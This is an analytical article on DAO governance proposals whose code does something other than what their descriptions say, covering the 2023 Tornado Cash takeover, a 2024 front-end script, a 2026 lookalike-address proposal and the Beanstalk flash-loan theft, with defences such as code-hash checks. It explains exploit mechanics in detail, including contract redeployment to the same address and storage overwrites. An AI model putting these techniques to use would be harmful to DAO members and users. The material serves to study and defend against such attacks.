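# Amendment proposals whose code hides effects different from their description

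## What reviewers read and what the system runs

A description-execution mismatch occurs when a proposed change to machine-enforced rules does something that its description neither states nor implies. The proposed change, or amendment, consists of a description, which is the text or screen display that people use to decide whether to approve it, and a payload, which is the code or encoded instructions that run if they do. The two can differ because people read the description while the machine runs the payload. In a legislature, by contrast, the words that members vote on are also the words that courts apply.

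The best-recorded cases come from organisations that keep their rules on a blockchain, because their proposals, votes and payloads are public. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 33 documented attacks on the governance of such organisations since 2016 and found that 26 centred on a mismatch between what reviewers read and what the system ran.

### The machinery

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program stored at an address on a blockchain and run by the network. Most of these cases involve Ethereum, a blockchain on which each contract has a balance of ether, the network's currency, and a persistent table of data called its storage. A contract can read and write only its own storage, according to the documentation for Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum contracts.

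The delegatecall instruction gets around this. It lets one contract run another contract's code while keeping its own storage, address and balance. Programmers use delegatecall to build proxies. A proxy keeps its address and data and passes incoming calls to a second contract that holds the logic, so an administrator can upgrade the system by pointing the proxy at a different second contract. The danger is that whoever supplies the borrowed code can use the calling contract's money and data. A single delegatecall inside a payload can do almost anything the calling contract could do.

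A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that holds its funds and rules in smart contracts and changes them by vote, usually weighted by how many tokens each member owns. Its governance contract records proposals, counts votes and runs the payload of any proposal that passes. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, argue that this contract should be the only way to change the DAO's other contracts. Many DAOs add a timelock, an enforced wait between approval and execution, and some appoint a guardian who can cancel a proposal that looks malicious.

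### One ordinary proposal

Many DAOs build on contract templates from the company OpenZeppelin. In the worked example in OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a DAO wants to give a team a grant of tokens from its treasury. The proposal contains the following.

| Part | Content in the grant example |
|---|---|
| Target address | The contract that manages the token |
| Ether to send | 0 |
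| Calldata (the encoded instruction) | transfer(team wallet, grant amount) |
| Description | "Proposal #1: Give grant to team" |

The top three rows are the payload. When the proposer submits all this, the governance contract computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data change, and uses the hash as the proposal's identifier. A day later, the contract fixes each account's voting power from the balances at that moment, so nobody can vote twice with the same tokens. Voting then stays open for a week. In the example, the proposal passes if a majority is in favour and the votes for and abstentions together reach 4% of the token supply.

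Next, someone queues the proposal. The governance contract doesn't store the payload, which saves on fees, so whoever queues or executes the proposal must resubmit it in full. The contract recomputes the identifier and looks for a successful proposal that matches. A payload with a different recipient would produce a different identifier and fail. A timelock then delays execution. According to Tally, a website where DAO members read and vote on proposals, the delay is two days for most systems. This gives people who dislike the decision time to withdraw their money. When the delay ends, a call to the execute function moves the tokens.

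Real proposals follow the same path with larger sums. From 20 to 25 December 2025, members of Uniswap, a token exchange that runs on smart contracts, voted on a new fee structure and the destruction of 100 million of Uniswap's own tokens. Brave New Coin reported more than 125 million votes for and 742 against, with 40 million needed. A two-day timelock followed, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025). *Uniswap Burns $596M in UNI After Near-Unanimous Governance Vote* (Oramas, 2025) reported that the tokens, worth nearly $600 million, had been destroyed by 29 December.

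The governance contract uses the description only as one input to the proposal's identifier, and the queueing and execution steps receive only a hash of the text. That stops anyone from rewording a proposal after the vote, but no step compares the wording with the calldata. A proposer could describe a transfer to his own wallet as "Give grant to team", and the contract would process it at every stage in the same way as an honest proposal.

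### Why approvers go by the description

Voters can look at the calldata, which Tally displays on its site, but it is a string of hexadecimal digits. A four-byte code for the function comes first, followed by the recipient and the amount in long fixed-width fields. The amount is usually in units so small that it carries eighteen extra zeros. A voter can learn to decode one transfer with a little practice, but a specialist needs some hours to decode a payload that makes several calls into contracts that call further contracts. Most token holders have neither the training nor much reason to spend the time.

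The usual tools do not help much. Tally may display a simulated outcome, but Cai and colleagues point out that the proposer submits it, so a voter cannot confirm that the simulation used the payload that will run.

Cai and colleagues assume in their threat model that voters rely on the description. They support this assumption with earlier studies of participation, but did not observe what voters open before they vote. The assumption seems safe for people who read proposals, but some members do not read them. In October 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to seize the assets of a DAO called Synthetify, and no member took part in the seven-day vote, according to Ma and colleagues. The DAO lost $230,000. So the fact that a bad proposal passed does not by itself show that its description fooled anyone.

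### A definition

Cai and colleagues define a mismatch with three objects and two functions. The objects are the description *d*, the payload *p* and the execution trace τ, the record of calls and state changes that the payload produces when it runs. The function ψ takes a payload to its trace, so τ = ψ(*p*). The function φ takes a description to the behaviour that a voter would expect from it. A test, Cons, then compares expected with actual behaviour, and a mismatch occurs when

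Cons(φ(*d*), ψ(*p*)) = False.

In the grant example, φ(*d*) is roughly "some tokens go from the treasury to the team", and the trace contains a transfer to a particular wallet. The trace is consistent with φ(*d*) if the wallet belongs to the team.

Cai and colleagues describe Cons as true when the expected behaviour follows from the actual trace. Taken literally, that would clear a payload that paid the grant and also made the proposer the owner of the treasury, since everything the voters expected did happen. When they label real proposals, they apply the reverse test, under which a proposal is mismatched if its trace contains at least one action that the description does not mention and that a reader could not infer from it. This rule catches hidden effects, and it is the better guide to the definition's purpose.

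φ is also imprecise in a way that notation can't fix, because it stands for what a reasonable member would infer, and reasonable members differ. "Give grant to team" specifies neither the wallet nor the amount. Most people would probably call a transfer of the whole treasury to the team a mismatch, but they would be relying on their sense of what grants are usually like, which appears nowhere in *d*.

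The trace depends on both the payload and the system's state at execution, but ψ as written leaves out the state. Cai and colleagues handle this with a side condition that anyone reproducing the trace must start from the same state. Including the state as *s* gives τ = ψ(*p*, *s*), which makes the difficulty clearer. The payload runs days after the vote, when the system is in a different state. OpenZeppelin's reference manual, *Governance*, warns that third parties or other proposals may change balances and access permissions in the meantime, so a proposal that would have worked on the day of submission may fail.

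### Three gaps between approval and effect

The expression ψ(*p*, *s*) helps distinguish three ways approvers can end up with something they did not agree to. These call for different remedies.

The plainest form is misdescription, where the text misstates the payload and anyone who decoded the payload would see it. Pepe Cash, a small DAO, approved such a proposal. Its proposer closely copied the text of an earlier, legitimate proposal and said the new one would send two thirds of a wallet's holdings, 4.026 trillion PCASH tokens, to a marketing wallet whose address he gave. The payload sent 12.62 trillion tokens, about three times as many, to an address he controlled. The calldata showed the actual recipient and amount throughout the vote. In July 2022, an attacker also recycled a description to target YAM, another DAO, with a payload that would have given him control of its governance contract.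 Ma and colleagues list that attempt as blocked.

In a substitution, the system runs different code from the code reviewers examined. The proposal's identifier doesn't prevent this because it covers only the target's address and the instruction sent there, not the program at that address. If the target is a proxy, its administrator can point it at new logic after the vote. For years, a deployer could also arrange to destroy a contract and put different code at the same address. An attacker used this method against the DAO Tornado Cash in 2023. Ethereum has since restricted it by allowing a contract to erase its own code only within the transaction that created it.

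One defence is to record a code hash, a fingerprint of the program, at review and compare it with the hash just before execution. This detects the contract that was destroyed and replaced, but not the change to the proxy's logic, because the proxy's own code stays the same. To catch that change, a reviewer would have to fingerprint every contract that the call reaches. Substitution is also possible without a blockchain trick, because software between the reviewer and the payload can display one transaction and submit another.

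The remaining case is the unseen effect, where reviewers examined the actual payload but nobody worked out what it would do. Suppose the grant is to be worth $100,000 and the payload calculates the number of tokens from a price feed when it runs. At a price of $2, the team receives 50,000 tokens. If the feed shows $0.20, the team receives 500,000, even though the description was true, the calldata was correct, and the code at every address was the code reviewers had read. Cai and colleagues explain that even a careful reader cannot fully predict a trace from the payload because it can depend on a price or the state of another contract. Simulation helps, but it only shows what happens from a given starting state. Covering states that have not arisen yet requires some form of proof.

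### Deceit, carelessness and error

The definition doesn't mention intent, so Cai and colleagues needed another rule to sort the mismatches they found. They call a proposal malicious only if its undisclosed action is high-risk (moving funds, changing an owner or role, or upgrading a contract) and its description actively obscures or contradicts that action. They call all other mismatches irresponsible, and their survey found 475 of these and 69 malicious ones. Many of the irresponsible proposals come from administrators who treat proposals as a change log and write "update", or a few characters of test text, for a payload that appoints a new administrator.

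The rule can misclassify proposals. One of the nine attacks that Cai and colleagues reported to the affected projects was a proposal to a DAO called Aggregated Finance. Its description was the single letter "a", and its payload contained a transfer of 90 ether. It was surely an attack, but the rule as stated would class it as irresponsible because the letter "a" contradicts nothing. The rule also cannot separate lies from honest errors, because a proposer who misunderstands his own payload and writes that control of the contracts will not change leaves the same evidence as one who lies.

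Whether a mismatch comes from carelessness, error or deceit makes little difference to a voter, because the payload runs either way. The cause matters much more to anyone building a check. A careless or mistaken proposer will correct the text when the check flags it, but a deceitful one will reword the text until the check no longer flags it.

### AI specifications

An AI specification is a statement of what an AI system may and may not do, and it comes in three forms. It can be a set of formulas in formal logic, which a program can try to prove that the system satisfies; the research programme known as guaranteed safe AI depends on specifications of this kind. It can be policy code, rules that software evaluates each time the system asks to open a file or use a tool. Or it can be plain language, such as a company's standing instructions to a chatbot. People amend all three, and the person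 who approves an amendment may well work from a summary, as a DAO member does. All the gaps described above can occur with formulas and policy code. With plain language, the text is itself the payload, so a reviewer who reads the whole final version has read what the model will receive. Only the unseen effect remains, but it is hard to detect because nobody can tell from a sentence how a model will behave once it has been added.

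## Tornado Cash, 2023 to 2026: three disguised proposals to one organisation

In May 2023 an attacker took over the governance of Tornado Cash by swapping a proposal's code after members had approved it. Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum, where people deposit cryptocurrency from one address and withdraw it to another so that nobody watching the blockchain can connect the two. *Tornado Cash DAO Incident分析与POC* (Chiu, 2025) explains that the mixing contracts have no upgrade mechanism, so no vote can change them. A DAO controls much of the surrounding system, including a treasury and the rules for relayers, who submit withdrawals for users in return for a fee. Members vote by locking TORN, the DAO's token, in its governance contract.

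In the OpenZeppelin template, a proposal lists a target and an encoded instruction. At Tornado Cash, a proposal is just the address of a contract that the proposer has written and deployed on the blockchain. If the proposal passes, the governance contract uses delegatecall to run the executeProposal function at that address, so the proposer's code can do anything the DAO can do. A guide in the project's code repository, *Governance upgrade to patch exploit vulnerability*, requires proposers to use verified code, meaning source code that a public website has compiled and matched to the program at the address. Members could therefore read the full source of the May 2023 proposal, and that source was genuine.

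### The takeover, step by step

*TornadoCash Governance Takeover*, which reproduces the attack in runnable code, gives the most detailed account of the stages. The attacker withdrew 10 ether from Tornado Cash itself, which hid where the money came from, and used it to buy 1,017 TORN, just enough to make a proposal. According to a summary on BestHub, a proposal requires 1,000 TORN, and a vote lasts three days and needs at least 25,000 votes.

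According to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, the proposal was presented as a way to penalise relayers who had cheated, using the same logic as a proposal that members had already passed, which *TornadoCash Governance Takeover* identifies as Proposal 16. The structure did match, but the attacker had added a function called emergencyStop, which only the contract's owner could call. Its single instruction was selfdestruct, which at that time let any contract erase its own code.

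0xvj, who wrote an explanation of the attack, thinks the attacker chose the name to hide the purpose. The name sounds like a safety feature, but that is an odd thing to put in a proposal contract, which runs once and has no continuing operation to stop. A proposer might say he wanted a way to withdraw a faulty proposal, and a reviewer in a hurry might well accept that.

Meanwhile the attacker used another account to create 100 new ones, each of which locked zero TORN in the governance contract. People noticed, but Rekt reports that they dismissed it as a failed attempt to exploit the voting system.

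Members approved the proposal on 20 May. Before anyone executed it, the attacker called emergencyStop, which erased the contract. He then put a different contract at the same address and executed the proposal, and the governance contract ran the new code.

That code edited a table. The governance contract records how many tokens each member has locked in a table called lockedBalance, and the entry for an account *a* sits in storage at the position

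keccak256(*a* ‖ 59),

where keccak256 is Ethereum's standard hash function, ‖ joins two strings of bytes, 59 is the table's own position among the contract's variables, and the program pads both values to 32 bytes before joining them. Anyone can work out these positions. Because delegatecall gave the new code write access to the governance contract's storage, it could go to the entry for each of the attacker's accounts and write in 10,000 TORN. None of those tokens existed. But the table was the contract's only record of who had locked what, so the accounts could now vote with the invented balances and withdraw real tokens that other members had deposited.

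Chiu treats the 100 deposits of zero as necessary to register the accounts with the voting system. *TornadoCash Governance Takeover* calls them a curiosity and says the attack would have worked without them. The second account seems right, because the formula yields a storage position for every possible address, whether or not its owner has ever made a deposit.

Published counts of the attacker's votes differ. A hundred accounts with 10,000 votes each make 1.0 million, but The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) and most other reports give 1.2 million, which would take 120 accounts. Either total was enough to outvote the 700,000 legitimate votes that Rekt reports. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, gives 70,000 legitimate votes, but that figure is probably missing a zero, since Behnke also reports that the attacker drained 483,000 TORN from the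 governance vaults.

### Why the same address could hold new code

Ethereum has two instructions for creating a contract, CREATE and CREATE2, and they compute the new contract's address differently:

CREATE: address = last 20 bytes of keccak256(rlp(sender, nonce))

CREATE2: address = last 20 bytes of keccak256(0xff ‖ sender ‖ salt ‖ keccak256(init code))

The sender is the account or contract that creates the new contract. A contract's nonce is a counter that goes up by one each time it creates another contract, and rlp is a standard way of packing values into bytes. The salt is a value the sender picks. The init code is the program that sets up the new contract, and 0xff is a constant that keeps the two kinds of address from colliding.

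Neither instruction appears to allow a swap. Using CREATE twice gives the second contract a new address because the sender's nonce has increased. Using CREATE2 twice with different init code also gives a new address, because the address depends on a hash of that code. Composable Security, a Polish auditing firm, shows how the attacker got around both limits by chaining the instructions together.

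The proposer wrote a factory contract that used CREATE2 to make a deployer contract. The deployer then used CREATE to make the proposal, taking the proposal's code from the factory. The deployer's address depended on the factory's address, the salt and the deployer's own init code, none of which he changed. The proposal's address depended only on the deployer's address and nonce, so neither address depended on the proposal's code.

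After the vote he destroyed the proposal and the deployer. Destroying the deployer reset its nonce. The factory then made the deployer again at its old address, and the deployer made a contract again with its old nonce, so the formula returned the address that members had approved. This time the factory supplied different code. (Explanations of the attack differ on whether a new contract's nonce starts at 0 or 1. It makes no difference, because it started at the same value both times.)

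Yajin Zhou of the security company BlockSec, whom Rekt quotes, said the attacker could have used a simpler method and created the proposal directly with CREATE2. The CREATE2 formula includes the init code but not the finished program that the init code leaves behind, and init code can fetch that program from somewhere else. According to Zhou, the attacker took the longer route because CREATE2 and self-destruction in the same place would have looked suspicious. With a deployer in between, a member who read the proposal's source saw the self-destruct function but not the CREATE2 instruction. To find that instruction, the member would have had to look up the contract that created the proposal, and then the contract that created that one.

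### What the attacker took

Chiu puts the theft at about 473,000 TORN, while Behnke and The Block give 483,000. The dollar figures vary much more, from about $750,000 to $2.7 million, mainly because they measure different things.

Behnke's figure of $2,173,500 is exactly 483,000 tokens at $4.50 each, roughly the market price after the news broke. The attacker could not sell at that price. By The Block's figures, he sold 379,000 TORN for $680,000 worth of ether, or about $1.79 a token, presumably because so large a sale pushed the price down. Rekt counts only the 430 ether (about $750,000) he had made by then, and OpenZeppelin (2023) repeats that estimate. He kept selling, and Fortune reported that by the end of the week about 470,000 of the tokens had been sold and the attacker had put 572 ether through Tornado Cash to launder it. Fortune valued the theft at more than $1 million, close to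 the $1.1 million that White gives for the whole attack in *Issue 28* of her cryptocurrency newsletter. The $2.7 million comes from the header of *TornadoCash Governance Takeover* and implies a price of about $5.60 a token, between the high of $7.30 on 20 May and the low of $3.75 on 21 May.

The lower figures are better estimates of the attacker's gain. Market value is the fairer measure of what members lost when their locked tokens were taken, though they could not all have sold at that price either.

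OpenZeppelin also lists $275 million as "funds at risk", which overstates the danger. That was roughly the amount in the mixing pools, and Rekt, the source OpenZeppelin cites, says the contracts do not allow anyone to drain it. The Block reports one exception, a pool on another network, Gnosis Chain, that governance could upgrade. The attacker could also have disabled or redirected the router, the contract through which deposits and withdrawals normally pass. But most of the money was safe because the developers had built the pools holding it so that no vote could change them, even to repair a fault.

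### Handing back control

On 21 May the attacker submitted another proposal, which would set the invented balances in his accounts back to zero. It passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). White noted that the DAO had no real choice, since the attacker held a majority of the votes, so the tally is poor evidence of what members wanted.

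His motives remain unclear. According to White, some people suspected that he wanted to raise the price of TORN before selling the rest. Fortune suggested that he probably did not care about running the DAO, since much of the money was already gone. Both could be true. Members had to review more code from the person who had just deceived them, and the governance contract still did not guarantee that the code they read would be the code that ran.

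### A check that came too early

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs and classifies the takeover as "proposal obfuscation". It says the takeover exposed a general weakness: nothing guarantees that a proposal's description matches its code. Behnke also blames the takeover on a deceitful description.

The description was deceitful, but an accurate one would not have been enough to prevent the takeover. A perfect checker comparing the text with the code during the vote would have flagged emergencyStop, because the attacker had said that the logic was the same as before. But if he had added a line saying that the function let the proposer cancel the proposal in an emergency, the description would have matched the code on every point, and the takeover could still have gone ahead. The security researcher samczsun, whom 0xvj quotes, warned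 members that "proposal logic can lie too".

The underlying fault was that members checked the code before it was final. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which something changes after a system checks it but before the system uses it. In the notation of the previous section, τ = ψ(*p*, *s*), the payload *p* never changed. It was an instruction to run whatever program was at a certain address. That program was part of the system's state *s*, and the attacker could rewrite the program whenever he liked.

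Before execution, the governance contract checked that the proposal had passed and was awaiting execution, and that there was a contract at the proposal's address. These checks would have stopped a proposal whose contract was missing, but they did not detect that a different contract had replaced the original.

The delay between the vote and execution gave the attacker time to make the swap. Anyone watching the approved address during those days could have seen the contract vanish and would have had good reason to raise the alarm, but the DAO had not arranged for anyone to watch.

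Better review might still have stopped the proposal. Reviewers could have tested the claim that it repeated the earlier Proposal 16 by comparing the two line by line, which would have revealed the extra function in minutes. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune that DAOs should have outsiders audit every proposal, but admitted that this would be slow and expensive and that almost nobody did it. Composable Security suggests cheaper measures, such as searching proposals for selfdestruct and rewarding people who report suspicious ones.

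These measures would probably have caught this attacker, who left the dangerous instruction in plain view. However, an audit, like a member's own reading, covers only the code as it stands that day, so there must also be a way to confirm that the code that eventually runs is the same.

### Recording a code hash

*TornadoCash Governance Takeover* recommends that the governance contract should check that the code about to run is the code members voted on, and stop if it isn't. If it uses a code hash, the contract only has to store and compare one short fingerprint.

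A developer using the name AlienTornadosaurusHex (2023), in *include tests with metamorphic factory*, had added tests for such a check by 22 May, two days after the takeover. (A "metamorphic" contract is one whose code someone can replace in this way.) The project published a later version as Proposal 22, *Governance upgrade to patch exploit*, which also replaced the contracts that pay rewards to people who lock TORN. The draft governance contract records the hash of the program at the proposal's address when someone submits the proposal. At execution it computes the hash again and runs the program only if the two match. Recording the hash at submission is better than recording it when voting ends, because an attacker might otherwise make the swap while members are still reading.

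If the hashes differed, the draft contract skipped the proposal, marked it as executed and published an event recording that the code had changed. The draft's author worried in a comment that other software might take "executed" to mean that the proposal had run. *Quick Review*, an assessment of the draft, suggested that the contract should reject the call with an error, leaving the proposal to expire 72 hours after the end of the delay. That seems the better design, because marking a proposal as executed when it never ran creates a small mismatch between what people read and what happened.

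The check fully prevents the method used in May 2023, but it covers only one program at one address, and proposals often depend on others. For example, one task of Proposal 22 was to install new logic for the relayer registry, the contract that lists relayers. A draft of the proposal contained only the address of that logic, which the developers had deployed separately. Dishonest developers could have made the logic contract replaceable and swapped it after the vote without changing the proposal's hash. Members who wanted full assurance would also have had to record the hashes of the new logic and of every contract it called.

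Proxies are harder still to check, because a proxy's logic cannot be identified from its own hash. A reviewer must record which logic contract the proxy points to and that contract's hash, then check that both still match just before execution. The reviewer must also know which contracts the payload will reach, which may depend on the system's state at execution. Simulating the proposal helps identify those contracts.

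One of the project's coding rules also makes the hash more useful. The guide tells proposers to keep settings such as addresses and amounts as constants or "immutable" values rather than in a contract's storage, because code run through delegatecall reads the governance contract's storage instead. Solidity writes constants and immutable values into the program itself, so the hash covers them, and nobody can change a recipient or an amount after submission without changing the hash.

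Finally, a later proposal could remove the hash check. Tornado Cash's governance contract sits behind a proxy, and an approved proposal can give the proxy new logic, which is how the DAO could add the check. The hash of a proposal that removed the check would match, so the check would not stop it.

### Ethereum's restriction on self-destruction

Some developers had wanted to abolish selfdestruct because it made replaceable contracts possible. In 2024 Ethereum adopted a compromise, EIP-6780, under which a contract can self-destruct only in the transaction that created it.

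Under this rule, the 2023 attack would fail when the attacker calls emergencyStop. The proposal and the deployer would both remain in place, and the deployer would keep its nonce, so the next contract it creates would get a different address. Unlike the hash check, the rule protects every DAO on Ethereum, including those that never revised their governance contracts.

It does leave a narrow gap, because an attacker could create a contract, submit it as a proposal and erase it, all in one transaction, then put something else at the address later. But the address would be empty throughout the vote, so a member who tried to read the code would find none. A DAO whose members approve proposals without opening them could still be fooled this way. The hash check would stop the attack, because the DAO's contract would have recorded the hash before the code was erased.

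The table sets the two remedies against the main ways in which a proposal can do harm.

| How the harm comes about | Code hash, recorded at submission | EIP-6780 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer destroys and replaces the contract during or after the vote | Stops it | Stops it |
| Proposer creates, submits and erases the contract in one transaction, then replaces it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Proposal is a proxy, or calls one, and someone changes the logic | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
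| Payload reads a price or balance that changes before execution | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Harmful code is there from the start | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The last row involves no technical trick. Both remedies keep the code that members had the chance to review unchanged, but they don't show whether that code is safe.

### The script of 2024

The next incident targeted the web front ends through which most people use Tornado Cash. These pages prepare users' transactions. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn* reports that in 2024 someone planted a malicious script in several of them. The script sent sensitive information about users' deposits to a server the attacker controlled. One of the victims was allegedly a hacker. The attack did not touch the governance contract's code.

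Protos does not explain how the script got into the front end. Token holders may have voted for a version that contained it, in which case the script was part of a proposal's payload and they missed it, as they had missed the meaning of emergencyStop. Or someone may have altered the files without a vote, which would make the incident an ordinary break-in in which no description misled anybody. Because Protos's account is consistent with both explanations, it is weaker evidence about disguised proposals than the 2023 case.

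In both cases, the attacker targeted users' secrets rather than the mixing contracts, which no vote could alter. The contracts accept a withdrawal from anyone who holds the right secret, and users were handling their secrets on a web page that other people could change.

The affected front ends were on IPFS, a network that identifies each file by a hash of its contents, so they already had something like the hash check. Anyone who alters a file changes its hash and has to get users to open the new version. The hash proves that a user has received a particular version unaltered, but it gives no protection if the version that the project recommends, or that a trusted link points to, contains the script.

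The project's voting page is also a web front end, so a bad script could show members the wrong description of an amendment or change their votes. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an accidental case at Tally, where a bug turned votes against proposals into votes in favour from 30 April to 19 August 2021. Users didn't notice, because the site showed them the transaction in a form that was hard to read. There is no sign that the bug changed a result, but nobody could have corrected a vote once the blockchain had recorded it. An attacker who altered a voting page on purpose could deceive voters in the same way that other attackers deceived the signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2025. Those signers saw one transaction on their screens and approved another.

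### The fee reform of June 2026

In June 2026 somebody submitted a proposal, supposedly to set up a new fee structure and a "dynamic deflationary economic model" for TORN. According to Protos, researchers at L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors networks built on Ethereum, gave the first warning. They noticed that the proposal pointed to an unverified contract, so members had no published source code to read. The researchers called this very unusual for Tornado Cash and a clear sign of malice. The proposer's address had also received its money only four days earlier, through Railgun, another privacy service.

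Sergey Shemyakov, a cryptography researcher, called the contract's logic convoluted and asked others to help examine it. Pascal Caversaccio of the Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security researchers, then said he thought it would replace the address of the DAO's governance contract with one that the attacker controlled and that began with the same 15 characters. The governance contract held $23 million worth of TORN. He also thought the proposal would make a similar switch in the contract that handles staking, the locking of tokens for rewards, and that the false governance address could wipe out any relayer's balance at will. He called the proposal a governance attack and urged members to reject it.

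These are the researchers' allegations, and Protos does not include a reply from the proposer. But a fee reform has no obvious innocent reason to install an address that begins with the same characters as the old one. The vote was still open when Protos reported, and no outlet appears to have published the result.

A lookalike address can deceive people because they rarely compare whole addresses. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits after the prefix "0x", and many websites and wallets show only a few characters at each end. Even when the full address is shown, people seldom read past the first ten or so characters. The governance address begins with 0x5efda50f22d34, and most people will accept a lookalike that starts with the same 15 characters, including the prefix.

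Making such an address takes computing power but no special skill. The attacker generates addresses until one begins with the right characters. CREATE2 makes this convenient because he can keep the same contract and change only the salt. If the 15 characters include the 0x prefix, he has to match 13 digits, which takes about 16¹³ or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, one machine would need around 52 days. If the count leaves out the prefix, the search takes 256 times as long, about 36 years on one machine or two weeks on a thousand. Matching all 40 digits would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

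A lookalike address can fool a person, but not a program that compares whole addresses. A review tool could also list every stored address that a proposal would change, with the old value beside the new. A member would then see that a proposal about fees was replacing the governance address, and would have reason to be suspicious without comparing any digits.

The repairs made after the 2023 takeover blocked the earlier attacker's method but did not protect against this proposal. On Caversaccio's reading, the harmful code was in the contract from the day of submission, so its hash at execution would have matched the recorded one and the attacker did not need selfdestruct. An attacker could still submit a harmful payload under an innocent description and hope that members would vote based on the description.

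The requirement for verified code also relied on people to follow it. The proposer ignored it, and the system accepted his proposal anyway. A governance contract cannot easily enforce such a rule, because it can read the program at an address but cannot check whether a website has published matching source code. The DAO could have asked someone to screen proposals, or had its voting page put a warning on unverified ones. Instead, researchers at other organisations happened to look at the proposal and raised the alarm.

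The reviewers in 2026 handled the warning sign better than observers in 2023, who saw a hundred accounts locking nothing and decided that it did not matter. But they had this sign only because the attacker had not published the source code. The 2023 proposer had published his, which gained members' trust. If the 2026 proposer had done the same, reviewers would have lost their first reason for suspicion, and anyone reading the source would have found a familiar-looking address in the middle of complicated arithmetic about fees.

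## Beanstalk and BonkDAO: when votes matter more than the disguise

The attacker who targeted Tornado Cash in 2023 needed other members' votes, so his proposal had to look routine to most voters. An attacker who controls enough votes himself doesn't have to persuade anyone, as long as nobody stops the proposal before it runs. The attacker who robbed the Beanstalk DAO in April 2022 had that control only during a single transaction, which was long enough for the theft.

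Beanstalk issues Bean, an Ethereum token with a target price of one dollar. Members who deposit Beans or certain related tokens in the Silo receive Stalk, which gives them votes. As gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis*, the governance code used delegatecall to run whatever program the proposer had named, so an approved proposal could do anything with the deposits. Members could ordinarily execute a proposal if it had a majority at the end of a vote lasting about a week. An emergency function called emergencyCommit let them execute it after only one day if it had two thirds of the votes.

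### Two proposals and an empty address

On 16 April the attacker swapped 73 ether for 212,858 Beans, according to Hoang and Nguyen's *How To Stole An Election*. Depositing them gave him the 0.1% of all Stalk that a proposer needed. He then submitted Beanstalk Improvement Proposals 18 and 19 (BIP-18 and BIP-19).

The theft and the proposed donation to Ukraine were clearly separate proposals, though some accounts treat them as one. Feichtinger and colleagues cite Beanstalk as a case in which a proposal claimed to donate money but stole it, and Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* also describes the harmful proposal as a disguised donation. But at a town hall meeting on the day of the theft, Beanstalk's creators spoke of two proposals submitted back to back, and Team Loan Rangers' *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), a student presentation, lists a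 separate blockchain transaction for each. Rekt's *Beanstalk* and gmhacker.eth both identify BIP-18 as the theft.

| | BIP-18 | BIP-19 |
|---|---|---|
| What people could see during the wait | A blank proposal | A payment of $250,000 to Ukraine and $10,000 to the proposer |
| Code at the target address during the wait | None | A contract named InitBip18, with published source code |
| What happened next | It ran and took the deposits | It probably never ran |

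Neither proposal had a description in the usual sense. None of the four inputs to the propose function, which gmhacker.eth reproduces, was text. People learned of BIP-19's connection to Ukraine from its contract, whose source code they could read on Etherscan, a website for inspecting Ethereum.

No one could read BIP-18's code beforehand, because the proposal pointed to an address that had no program yet. According to notes that Beanstalk (2022) published two days after the theft, the attacker put the code there almost immediately before it ran. Team Loan Rangers say that he did so in the same transaction. He could name the address in advance because he used CREATE2, whose formula gives a contract's address before the contract exists.

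The real attack was a substitution like the one at Tornado Cash, except that the version open to review was empty. Readers who know the attack only from gmhacker.eth's reproduction could easily miss this, because that simplified version has the hostile code already on the blockchain when the proposal is submitted. It therefore looks as though reviewers overlooked a theft they could have found in the code.

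The hash check that Tornado Cash's developers later drafted would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, because the contract would have recorded the hash of an empty address at submission and found a different hash at execution. Ethereum's restriction on selfdestruct would have made no difference, since the attacker did not need to destroy anything. In *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, Stephens recommends the simpler rule of rejecting any proposal whose target has no code yet, but he concedes that this would not have stopped the attack on Tornado Cash.

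### A majority for one transaction

A little over a day after submitting the proposals, the attacker borrowed about $1.04 billion in flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled. He turned the money into tokens that the Silo accepted and deposited them. Estimates of his share of the Stalk range from 67% to 80%, all above the threshold. He then called emergencyCommit on BIP-18, took the deposits and repaid the loans.

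The loans worked because emergencyCommit counted whatever Stalk existed when it ran. Beanstalk had stricter rules for budget votes, which took place off the blockchain. According to the rules Hoang and Nguyen quote, those votes counted only the Stalk each account held when a proposal was submitted. In a summary quoted by CoinDesk (2022), the project's leaders acknowledged that the emergency count had no protection against flash loans.

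gmhacker.eth says that both proposals ran. Hoang and Nguyen's list of the steps in the transaction shows emergencyCommit running for BIP-18 only, followed by a payment of 250,000 USDC, a dollar-backed token, to Ukraine's donation address. BIP-19 would have paid in Beans. So the donation that Ukraine received seems to have come out of the stolen money, which the attacker was under no obligation to share.

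The usual figure for the loss, $182 million, is the security company PeckShield's estimate, according to Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022). The development team's statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), gives about $77 million in assets other than Beans. The creators explain that the larger figure includes Beans at their price before the attack. There were about 108 million Beans, roughly enough to fill the gap, and they lost 90% of their value straight afterwards. This explanation is better than the one in Cyfrin Updraft's *Case Study*, which puts the attacker's profit at $76 million and attributes the remaining $106 million to loan and trading fees. Stephens also offers an explanation similar to Cyfrin Updraft's. The fees can't have been that high, because by Hoang and Nguyen's figures the interest on the main loan, of a billion dollars, came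 to about $900,000.

### What the disguise achieved

The donation did not win the attacker any of the votes he needed, though it may have helped him by keeping people calm for a day.

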